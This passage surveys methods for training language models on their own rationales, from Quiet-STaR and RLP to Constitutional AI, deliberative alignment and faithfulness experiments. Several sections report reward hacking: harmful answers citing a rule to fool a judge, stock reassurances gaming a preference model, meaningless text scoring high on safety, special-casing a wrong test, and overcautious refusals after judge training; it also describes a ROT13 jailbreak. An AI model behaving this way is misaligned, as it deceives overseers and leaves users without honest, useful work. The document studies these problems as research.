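Voting also doesn't assess the reasoning behind an answer. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the rationales leading to a popular answer were flawed, even when the answer was right. Its method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether its reasoning is correct and measures the probability that it replies "true". Each response's score is this probability multiplied by the model's confidence in the answer given that reasoning, and DPO trains the model to prefer responses with higher scores. The table compares CORE-PO with training on votes, with each model giving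 a single response by greedy decoding. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and the MATH problems are from the hardest level.

| Model and training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, votes | 85.7 | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CORE-PO | 86.8 | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 90.0 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 45.4 |
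| Qwen2.5-7B, votes | 91.0 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CORE-PO | 91.3 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 49.6 |

The model's confidence in its own reasoning helped most on the multiple-choice questions, where bad reasoning can easily lead to the right option. On the hardest mathematics problems, it did no better than voting. Because the model judges its own reasoning, the method can miss mistakes that the model doesn't recognize. The better accuracy also doesn't show that the method would keep working with longer training.

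### Improving answers without training

A model can also learn from its attempts at a problem without any change to its weights. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a method that repeats three steps on a single problem:

1. The model writes one or more solutions, each with a different strategy.
2. It chooses the best solution so far.
3. It compares the others with this one, adds what went wrong to a list of things to avoid, and plans new strategies.

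The list becomes part of the prompt for the next round. In mathematics, it also records answers the model has already rejected. With a majority vote over 64 rounds, two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, solved all 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. This was better than a vote among 64 independent attempts.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models on 203 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9% for o4-mini and from 57.1% to 71.9% for o3. Each model wrote its own test cases, and a computer ran each solution on them. For o4-mini, planning strategies and keeping a list added 3.0 points, and running the tests added another 7.4. Most of that model's gain therefore depended on outside feedback from running the code, although its tests could still miss mistakes.

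This method can't cause the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found, because a bad judgment affects only the current problem. But the list starts empty for each new problem, so the model has to repeat all the rounds and is no better at solving the next problem in one attempt. To make the improvement last, developers would have to train the model on the solutions it found, and any mistakes it made in choosing the best solution would then enter the training data.

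## Objectives that have no single right answer

A program can check a number against an answer key, but not an explanation, a summary or a refusal, because many versions would be acceptable. Some methods therefore use ordinary text as the target and reward rationales that make the next words easier to predict. Others state the objective in words, for example as a list of safety rules, and have a model judge responses against it.

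### Quiet-STaR

Writers leave out much of their reasoning. A proof skips steps that its readers can supply, and a conversation makes sense only to someone who can guess what the speakers want. STaR can't learn from such text because it needs questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) describes a more general version that can learn from any web page:

1. After every token in the text, the model samples several short rationales, or thoughts.
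2. It predicts the tokens that follow, with and without each thought, and a small network combines the two predictions.
3. Training makes a thought more likely if it helped the prediction more than the other thoughts at the same position did.

Writing thoughts for one position at a time would take far too long. But a single pass of a transformer gives a prediction at every position, so the model can begin a thought after every token at once. In "the cat sat", the thoughts after "the", "cat" and "sat" might begin with "orange", "saw" and "down". Each of these words continues a different opening, so together they don't form a sentence. A mask stops each thought from attending to the others.

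At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text with thoughts in it. The small network, or mixing head, softens this by computing a weight w for each thought. The combined scores for the possible next tokens are

z = w · z_thought + (1 − w) · z_base,

where z_thought holds the raw scores after the thought and z_base the scores without it. When w is close to zero, the thought has almost no effect. The model can therefore stay close to its old predictions early in training and rely more on its thoughts as they improve.

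The reward for thought j is

rⱼ = log p(next n tokens | text so far, thought j) − the average of this quantity over all thoughts at that position.

Suppose one thought gives the next tokens a probability of 20% and another gives them 5%. The logarithms are −1.6 and −3.0, which average −2.3, so the rewards, measured from that average, are +0.7 and −0.7. The reward covers several tokens because the next word alone often has little to do with the reasoning. To score the third token ahead, the model reads the two real tokens before it instead of its own guesses.

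The researchers found training more stable when they ignored negative rewards. The model then learns only from its better attempts, as in STaR, but the method gives more weight to the thoughts that helped most.

Quiet-STaR trained the base model Mistral 7B on technical web pages. When the model then answered benchmark questions directly, without examples or further fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Models trained with longer thoughts improved more, while training on more general web text gave smaller gains.

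An earlier method that added a single "pause" token in place of a thought raised CommonsenseQA scores only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered GSM8K scores. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the earlier result with the row of dots.

The hidden thoughts also helped when the model wrote out a visible chain of thought. On 128 GSM8K problems, the accuracy of a majority vote among eight responses rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. This is a rough estimate, because the difference is about nine problems. Even without hidden thoughts, visible reasoning with a majority vote was far more accurate (40.6%) than hidden thoughts alone (10.9%).

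Averaged over all tokens, predictions barely improved. Most of the improvement was on a minority of hard tokens, which makes sense because completing "the person is run-" doesn't require reasoning. In one chemistry text, the model generated a thought saying that making magnesium nitride starts with magnesium, which helped it predict that the first step was to heat magnesium. This resembles the example of France's capital, in which a rationale supplies a fact that links two others.

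The model still writes a thought after every token, whether or not it helps, so 16-token thoughts add at least 16 tokens for each token of text. The mixing head can give no weight to a useless thought, but only after the model has written it. In several runs, benchmark accuracy also fell later in training. The researchers suspect that the role of the thoughts changed over time, since nothing in the training rewarded them for answering questions.

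### Reasoning during pretraining

Quiet-STaR started from a pretrained model, but two methods from 2025 make reasoning part of the pretraining objective. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads a text up to some position, writes a long rationale and then predicts the next token. It receives a positive reward if its token matches the real one and zero otherwise, however persuasive the rationale. This turns any text into a large set of problems with known answers.

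Rewarding a model only when its prediction exactly matches the next word encourages overconfidence. Suppose the next word in some context is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A model that always outputs "tea" is right 60% of the time, while one that outputs each word as often as it occurs is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The first model therefore earns more reward on average, even though it never outputs "coffee".

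A reward based on log-likelihood doesn't have this problem, because its average is highest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *RLP* (2025) uses such a reward:

r = log p(next token | text, rationale) − log p(next token | text).

If a rationale raises the probability of the real next token from 10% to 25%, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the rationale makes the prediction worse, the reward is negative. Quiet-STaR's reward only compares thoughts with each other, so the best of several thoughts can earn a positive reward even if all of them made the prediction worse. Training with the log-ratio reward needs no separate verifier, and it works on web pages, academic papers and fine-tuning data. It raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight benchmarks by 19%.

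Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that a model should not always aim to reproduce what a document says next, since the document may be badly written, false or harmful. In their work at Meta, a stronger model judges the continuations and can accept a good one that differs from the original.

They apply this to reasoning in a stage between pretraining and the usual final training. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserts thoughts into ordinary text, and the smaller model learns to imitate the result. The smaller model then reads the beginning of other passages, writes its own thoughts and continues the text. The larger model compares each continuation with the real one and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough in meaning and 0 otherwise.

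The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent. In every row, the model also went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average covers five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

| Training before the final stage | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary text | 33.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 71.6 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
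| Text with inserted thoughts, then own thoughts | 79.3 | 46.1 | 38.4 |

Most of the improvement came from distillation, in which the model imitated thoughts written by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning on its own thoughts added 3.6 points to the average, but it used data more efficiently than fine-tuning. In a version with less fine-tuning, 0.9 billion tokens of reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.5% to 37.9%, while an additional 2.7 billion tokens of fine-tuning raised it only to 34.8%.

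Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, gained much less. It already solved 90.7% of GSM8K problems before the final stage. Fine-tuning on inserted thoughts lowered this to 63.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.1%. Only the science benchmark clearly improved, from 38.8% to 42.5%. The large gains on Llama may depend on how little reasoning was in its earlier training.

### The likelihood of a reference answer

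The same kind of reward can help with questions that have a written answer but no fixed wording. For example, a model asked why bread dough rises might write that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, while the reference answer says that gas from fermentation stretches the dough. A word-for-word comparison would reject the response. Instead, the model can write only a rationale r, and a program can compute p(y|x,r), the probability the model assigns to the reference answer y given the question x and the rationale.

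On average, this reward equals the reward from exact matching. If the model sampled an answer after r and earned 1 for reproducing y exactly, its expected reward would be p(y|x,r). Computing the probability directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer, which matters a great deal when answers are long. If the model gives each token of a 30-token reference answer a probability of 0.8, it would reproduce the whole answer about once in 800 attempts. If a better rationale raises each probability to 0.85, it would do so about once in 130. A group of 16 sampled answers would seldom reveal this difference, but it can be measured directly from the computed probabilities.

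Because such probabilities are tiny, developers often use perplexity, which is exp(−log p(y|x,r) / n) for an answer of n tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and in this example it falls from 1.25 to 1.18.

Using the logarithm also changes which rationales training favors. The average of log p(y|x,r) over a model's rationales can never exceed log p(y|x), the quantity that TRICE maximizes, and it falls far below it when some rationales make the reference answer very unlikely. Suppose a model could reason in two ways. The first gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, and the second always gives it 0.3. The first has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.3), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−1.2 against −3.5). A logarithmic reward therefore discourages ways of reasoning that occasionally go badly wrong, even if they often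 succeed.

Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and others that rewards based on perplexity work reasonably well for tasks without a checker. But such a reward measures how well a rationale prepares the model to write one particular reference answer, so it can favor a rationale that anticipates the reference's phrasing over one that leads to an equally good answer in different words.

### Constitutional AI

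Some goals, such as avoiding harm, may have no reference answer, but developers can still describe what they want in words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using 16 written principles and no human labels for harm. The usual method at the time relied on tens of thousands of human judgments, which nobody could read through to find out what goals the model had learned.

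They began with a model that people's feedback had trained only to be helpful, and which therefore often went along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The rest of the first stage works as follows:

1. The model reads its own response and an instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, to point out what is harmful in it. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
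2. It reads a second instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The new response advises against the idea.
3. The model repeats this with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. The researchers delete the critiques and earlier drafts, pair each revision with the original request, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the result.

This stage used about 183,000 requests. People wrote about 42,000 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The training data also included ordinary helpful responses so that the model would stay useful. This stage is a form of context distillation, since the model learns to write directly what it previously wrote only after a critique. Every revision goes into the training data without filtering.

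The second stage replaces human judgments of harm with a model's, though judgments of helpfulness still come from people. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each request, and a separate feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical and polite person would more likely give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two responses become training data for a preference model, which learns to score single responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to write responses that score well.

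Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing a response. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this made larger models considerably better at picking the right response. But the model usually named one option by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities it then assigned were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting each probability to between 40% and 60%.

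A short calculation suggests why such a crude limit works. Under the standard choice model, which DPO also uses, a preference model learns scores for responses A and B such that σ(score_A − score_B) matches the label q. The best difference in scores is therefore log(q/(1 − q)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% but only 0.4 for a label of 60%. The limit preserves which response is preferred and removes most of the incentive to push the two scores far apart.

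Crowdworkers then compared responses and judged the second-stage models to be more harmless than the first-stage models and those trained on human feedback, without much loss of helpfulness. Models whose feedback included reasoning were slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the others. The models also rarely gave evasive answers to sensitive questions, whereas an earlier model trained on human judgments had often replied that it couldn't answer. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, since the new crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless.

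### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data, but the trained model never reads them and doesn't reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and how to apply them. The company used it for its o-series models, including o1:

1. The researchers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
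2. They put the relevant safety rules into its prompt, together with a request from a category such as violence or extremism. The model reasons about how the rules apply and answers.
3. A judge model that can also read the rules scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
4. They remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, rationales and answers.
5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers that the model writes without the rules in its prompt.

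The rationales quote and discuss the rules, so the model learns both the rules and how to reason about them. Unlike the solution to a single problem, the rules stay useful on later requests, when the model has to recall them from its weights.

In one example, a user writes a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and tells the model not to show the decoded message. The model decodes the request, which asks about making untraceable payments so that the police can't find the user. It then considers the policy on helping people break the law, notes that the cipher is probably a trick, and refuses.

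The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* usefully summarizes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". However, Bai and colleagues had already used chains of thought in constitutional AI to judge responses. The new part is that the trained model itself reasons about the rules every time it answers.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On StrongREJECT, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, o1 resisted better than the others. It also did well on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both results matter because a model can easily improve on one test at the expense of the other by refusing more or less often. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 also reasoned better than the other models and differed from them in many other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz,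 a writer on AI, adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed these attacks for models without such training, so new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

### Later tests and variants

Other researchers have repeated parts of the recipe on open models. *STAR-1* (2025) describes written policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of several AI companies. GPT-4o sorted requests into these categories, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about roughly 41,000 combinations of request and policy. The final training set has only about 1,000 examples. Training another model on them is distillation, because that model learns to imitate R1's reasoning.

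Fine-tuning on such rationales does not help every model equally. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that it raised the safety score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, which combines a transformer with a different kind of network, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than a DeepSeek-based model but finished with a lower one after the same training, so having less room to improve can't explain its smaller gain. The gains also varied between datasets, and fine-tuning for safety could weaken a model's reasoning. *Beyond SFT* recommends reinforcement learning for these reasons.

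*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in models trained to reason about safety rules back to their base models, and uses this finding to make their responses safer at inference time. If the finding is right, this training teaches models new behavior without fully removing the unsafe behavior they already had.

Reinforcement learning with a judge can make a model overcautious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that during this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to their earlier level, but the model's willingness to help with harmless requests fell by 10.5%, even though the judge scored both kinds of request. A later distillation stage lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised willingness to help with harmless ones by 9.9%. After both stages, the model refused a few percent more harmful requests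 than before and was about as willing to help with harmless ones.

OpenAI later changed the objective because rules about when to refuse work badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses, such as how to set off fireworks electrically. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) judges the safety of the answer instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, so the model can give as much help as the rules allow. This required new rules and judgments, but it kept the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment and the same way of turning rules into training data.

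### Reasoning that cites a rule without following it

A common objection to these methods is that a model can learn to satisfy the judge without following the rule. It might write that the policy forbids instructions for breaking into a network, call its answer general education, and then give the instructions. How easily this could fool the judge depends on what the judge reads.

| Method | Objective | Verifier | Text reused in training |
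|---|---|---|---|
| *Quiet-STaR* | Make the following text more probable | The real text | Thoughts that help more than average |
| *Reinforcement Pre-Training* | Name the next token | Exact match with the text | Rationales and predictions |
| *RLP* | Predict better than without a rationale | The real text | Rationales |
| Tan and colleagues | Continue a text with the right meaning | A larger model | Thoughts and continuations |
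| Reference likelihood | Make a known answer more probable | The reference answer | Rationales |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Remove harm named by a principle | None after the revision | Revisions without the critiques |
| Constitutional AI, second stage | Give the response a principle favors | A preference model trained on AI choices | New responses |
| Deliberative alignment, fine-tuning | Reason about the rules and follow them | A judge that reads the rules | Rationales and answers, without the rules in the prompt |
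| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning | Give an answer that follows the rules | The same kind of judge, reading only the answer | New rationales and answers |

Text prediction is least exposed to the objection, since a model's rationale can't change the real text. With a judge, the risk is greatest when the judge reads the rationale. In deliberative alignment, this happens only while the researchers are choosing examples for fine-tuning. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, points out that during reinforcement learning the judge sees the request and the answer but not the reasoning. Quoting a rule in the rationale therefore doesn't raise the score, and an answer that breaks the rule should still get a low one. The main reason for hiding the reasoning from the judge was that penalizing bad thoughts could teach a model to leave them out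 of its rationale and act on them anyway.

However, nothing in this stage rewards the model for applying the rule correctly in its rationale. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to structure its reasoning, then rewards both the safety reasoning and the final answer. Its model did modestly better than the alternatives on a separate test of moral choices. This suggests that the model learned more than a set phrase, but rewarding the reasoning can also train the model to write rationales that look good to the judge.

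Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were usually more harmless than the original responses. Critiques helped smaller models, but large models did about as well when they revised the response without one. A model can therefore reason poorly about a principle and still give a good answer. The method's first stage removes the critiques before training, so the model doesn't directly learn to imitate their errors.

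In the second stage, the preference model that judges answers can also reward bad ones. Models trained for too long became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses. These phrases scored well with the preference model whether or not they suited the conversation. Rewording the principles to discourage overreactions helped, as did using many principles instead of one.

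Tan and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a version of pretraining aimed at safety. When they trained a model on its own continuations without a judge, it began writing meaningless strings of words and symbols. These scored 99.5% on safety, compared with 76.9% for the original model, but beat the original's continuations on quality only 2% of the time. When they used a judge that scored both quality and safety, the model reached 91.1% on safety and its quality improved too.

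Adding a second objective brings a new risk if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a response gets one point for safety and one for helpfulness. A refusal earns only the safety point, but a harmful answer that opens by citing the safety rule earns both if the judge mistakes the citation for compliance. If one of eight attempts is such an answer and the other seven are refusals, GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal an advantage of −0.38. Training can therefore make harmful answers of this kind the model's usual behavior, even if the judge's mistake is rare at first.

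*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) proposes a way to test a judge before a developer relies on it. The first step is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels to see whether it more often passes harmful responses or flags safe ones. The second is to train a model on the judge's verdicts and use other judges to measure whether harmful responses have become rarer. Because similar judges can make the same mistakes, two people also label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps. Testing during training matters most, since a judge that does well on ordinary responses may fail on ones that a model has learned to tailor to it.

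Another safeguard is to check the judge against facts, where they are available. Tan and colleagues trained models to judge their own answers after giving them. In mathematics, they rewarded a model for a verdict only if it agreed with a program that checked the answer. Using these verdicts to choose among eight solutions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 8.6 points over a single solution, depending on the benchmark. For safety tasks, they had to use a larger model's verdicts as the standard. A model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to agree with those verdicts about 89% of the time, but it could also have learned the larger model's mistakes.

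Mowshowitz worries most about mistakes that are present from the start. Deliberative alignment trains a model further on its own reasoning and judgments, so a flaw in the rules or in the model's reading of them could grow with each round. Human reviewers check the finished model, but they can catch only problems they recognize. Mowshowitz still considers the method good for its narrower purpose of helping a model that already accepts the rules apply them more carefully. The test results support that use, but they don't show that a model's stated reason for obeying a rule is its real reason, which is a problem for rationales of every kind.

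## What a model learns from a rationale besides the answer

A model that trains on rationales can learn sound steps, habits of searching and checking, or traits that have nothing to do with the task. A check of the final answer can't tell these apart. It helps to separate three properties of a rationale:

- It is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps.
- It is useful if it raises accuracy, either for the model that writes it or for a model that trains on it.
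- It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Suppose a model is asked for 7 × 8 + 2. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 and answers 56 because of that step, the rationale is faithful but invalid. If it writes 7 × 8 = 56 and 56 + 2 = 58 but copies its answer, 58, from the prompt, the rationale is valid but unfaithful. A model can also guess the right answer after invalid reasoning, and training on irrelevant reasoning can even make a model more accurate.

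### Traces from the wrong maze

A program can't easily check reasoning in ordinary language, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with the search algorithm A*. The search trace lists every cell the algorithm considered or finished with, and the path to the goal follows the trace. Because A* has exact rules, another program can replay a trace and find any illegal step, such as entering a wall.

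The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, using 500,000 mazes for each. Some models saw each maze with its own trace. Others saw each maze with a different maze's trace, followed by the right path for the original maze. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each model solved. The cave mazes, which a random walk carves out, were unlike anything in training.

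| Training mazes | Training text | Same kind of maze | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Path only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Own trace and path | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Swapped trace and path | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls | Own trace and path | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped trace and path | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically described a search of some other maze, starting from the wrong cell, and then gave a correct path. Even the models trained on the right traces sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid trace. This happened in 2% of correct solutions for mazes without loops, 19% for mazes with scattered walls, and 48% for mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

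Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix this. GRPO raised the scattered-walls model from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, the share stayed at about 98%.

It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore the content of traces that are always irrelevant, but not of traces that are sometimes right.

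Trace length was also a poor guide to the work a maze required. On familiar mazes without loops, the models' traces were longer when A* needed more steps (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation for the same model was 0.02. Given 100 grids with no walls, a model solved only five and often wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial grade-school mathematics problems. Small models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, but still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar types. The paper cautions that a model may still do useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid. The same caution applies to the maze experiment, and neither experiment measures faithfulness.

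### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Large pretrained models respond differently to altered training text. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They altered the solutions in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. One version instead used a similar number of solutions with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks.

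| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Unaltered solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 52.0 |
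| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Their results for shuffled, deleted and replaced steps support the claim about structure. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. In He and colleagues' experiment, shuffling a finished rationale did no harm, probably because the model could still find the answer in it. But a model trained on shuffled steps has no examples of how one step leads to the next.

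The claim that content doesn't matter is too strong, since accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so replacing 70% of the digits with random ones still leaves about 37% of them correct. That was apparently enough for the model to keep the arithmetic it already knew. A solution with a wrong final answer may also contain only one mistake, so most of its steps can still be worth imitating. Removing "wait" and similar words did much less damage than suppressing expressions of uncertainty in self-distillation, probably because the steps that recheck earlier work stayed in the text.

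Other experiments also find that wrong answers do limited harm. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares Qwen3 base models trained only on correct long rationales with others trained only on incorrect ones. The incorrect rationales produced most of the improvement in mathematics that the correct ones did, and average results in science, coding and general reasoning were nearly identical. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered rationales scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, and one trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3%. The smaller size of the filtered set may account for some of the difference, but the filter also removed many long attempts at hard problems, which show the most exploration.

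*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers another explanation, that rationales written by a model are closer to what the student model would write anyway. In its experiments, even those with wrong answers could teach the student more than correct rationales written by people. By contrast, *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that removing solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning improves fine-tuning. Both findings can be true, because a failed attempt at a hard problem may consist mostly of good reasoning, while a flawed solution with the right answer may teach a model to skip an essential step.

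### From small puzzles to large models

The maze models learned everything from their training text, whereas Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved more than half of the test problems. A few thousand rationales mainly change how such a model uses skills it already has, so the maze experiment can't show what would happen to a large model trained on irrelevant reasoning. In the closest equivalent, Li and colleagues replaced every step with steps from other solutions, which left the model worse than before training. But their altered rationales mixed steps from many solutions, while each swapped maze trace was coherent in itself.

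Valmeekam and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with traces written in English sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. The corridor mazes also have no loops, but a different program generated them.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Corridor mazes | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
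| Own trace and path | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped trace and path | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on swapped traces still led to much higher accuracy than no training. But training on paths alone worked slightly better than training on swapped traces, and much better on caves. The swapped traces added nothing for this model, while the right ones helped a great deal on corridor mazes. With the right traces, every correct path on the first two kinds of maze also followed a valid trace. Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which would explain why it needed so little help.

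A correct answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning, and this is the finding that generalizes best. The stronger claim, that a rationale's relevance doesn't matter for learning, so far holds only for small models trained from scratch.

### Examples that a model writes for itself

A related question is whether self-written text helps because of what it says or because the model goes through the process of writing it. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested this by varying the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In one version, the model made up a related problem, answered it and then solved the test question, all in one reply. In another, the prompt included a problem and answer the model had written earlier as an example. The main tests did not use chain-of-thought prompting, so accuracy was low.

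All five models did best on both GSM8K and MATH when they wrote the example and solved the question in one reply. GPT-4.1, for instance, solved 57.9% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 49.1% when given a finished example and 48.8% with no example. Several control conditions for GPT-4o on MATH help narrow down the cause.

| What the model does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Solves the question with no example | 33.3 |
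| Reads a finished example it wrote earlier | 32.6 |
| Reads an example taken from the one-reply version | 33.7 |
| Copies out a finished example, then solves the question | 35.9 |
| Writes a new example, then solves the question | 37.9 |

The third row rules out the explanation that the one-reply version simply produced better examples. Copying an example helped somewhat, so part of the benefit comes from having the text in the model's own reply. The length of that text explains little of the benefit. Llama-3.3-70B solved 33.8% of GSM8K problems when it wrote 50 random letters instead of an example, compared with 32.7% with no example and 35.2% with a real one.

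Gwak and colleagues attribute the benefit to creating the problem, but another of their results shows that the text matters too. When Llama also explained why it had chosen each problem, its accuracy rose to 45.5% in the one-reply version and from 33.6% to 41.6% with finished examples. This effect is much larger than that of writing an example instead of reading one.

Writing an example may partly substitute for a rationale. With chain-of-thought prompting, writing an example raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MATH only from 75.4% to 76.6%, a smaller gain than without such prompting. These experiments don't show the effect of training on the examples, but they do show that text that helps the model writing it may be of little help to a model that only reads it.

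### Reasoning about cheating behind honest answers

A filter on answers can leave unwanted traits in the training data because fine-tuning acts on the whole text. For question x, rationale r and answer y, it raises

log p(r,y|x) = log p(r|x) + log p(y|x,r),

but the filter looks only at y. If a rationale has 500 tokens and the answer has ten, 98% of the tokens that training makes more likely are ones that nobody checked. How common a trait is after filtering depends on how it affects the chance of passing:

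P(trait | accepted) = P(trait) · P(accepted | trait) / P(accepted).

If the trait has no effect on the answer, the filter doesn't make it any rarer.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests this with cheating on programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The experiment had four steps:

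1. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It cheated in 28% of its solutions.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones, using another model as a judge and checking many by hand.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining prompts, rationales and programs.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every program in its training data was honest. When the researchers instead left the prompts unchanged, training on honest solutions made the model cheat less often.

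The rationales in the training data suggest why. In half of them, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a workaround and then wrote a correct program. The filter accepted this solution, and training on it made the model more likely both to consider a workaround and to write a correct program.

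Such thoughts can remain in the training data even after a perfect filter removes every solution that cheats. Suppose 60% of the original solutions mention the tests, and 40% of those cheat, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 28% of all solutions cheat, and removing them lowers the share that mention the tests only from 60% to 50%.

The procedure is context distillation, as in deliberative alignment, but with an instruction to cheat in place of safety rules. Its effect also depended on the model. When other OpenAI models were trained on the same solutions, GPT-4o cheated more often than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated less often because they had already cheated a lot. All of these models still cheated more than they did after training with unchanged prompts.

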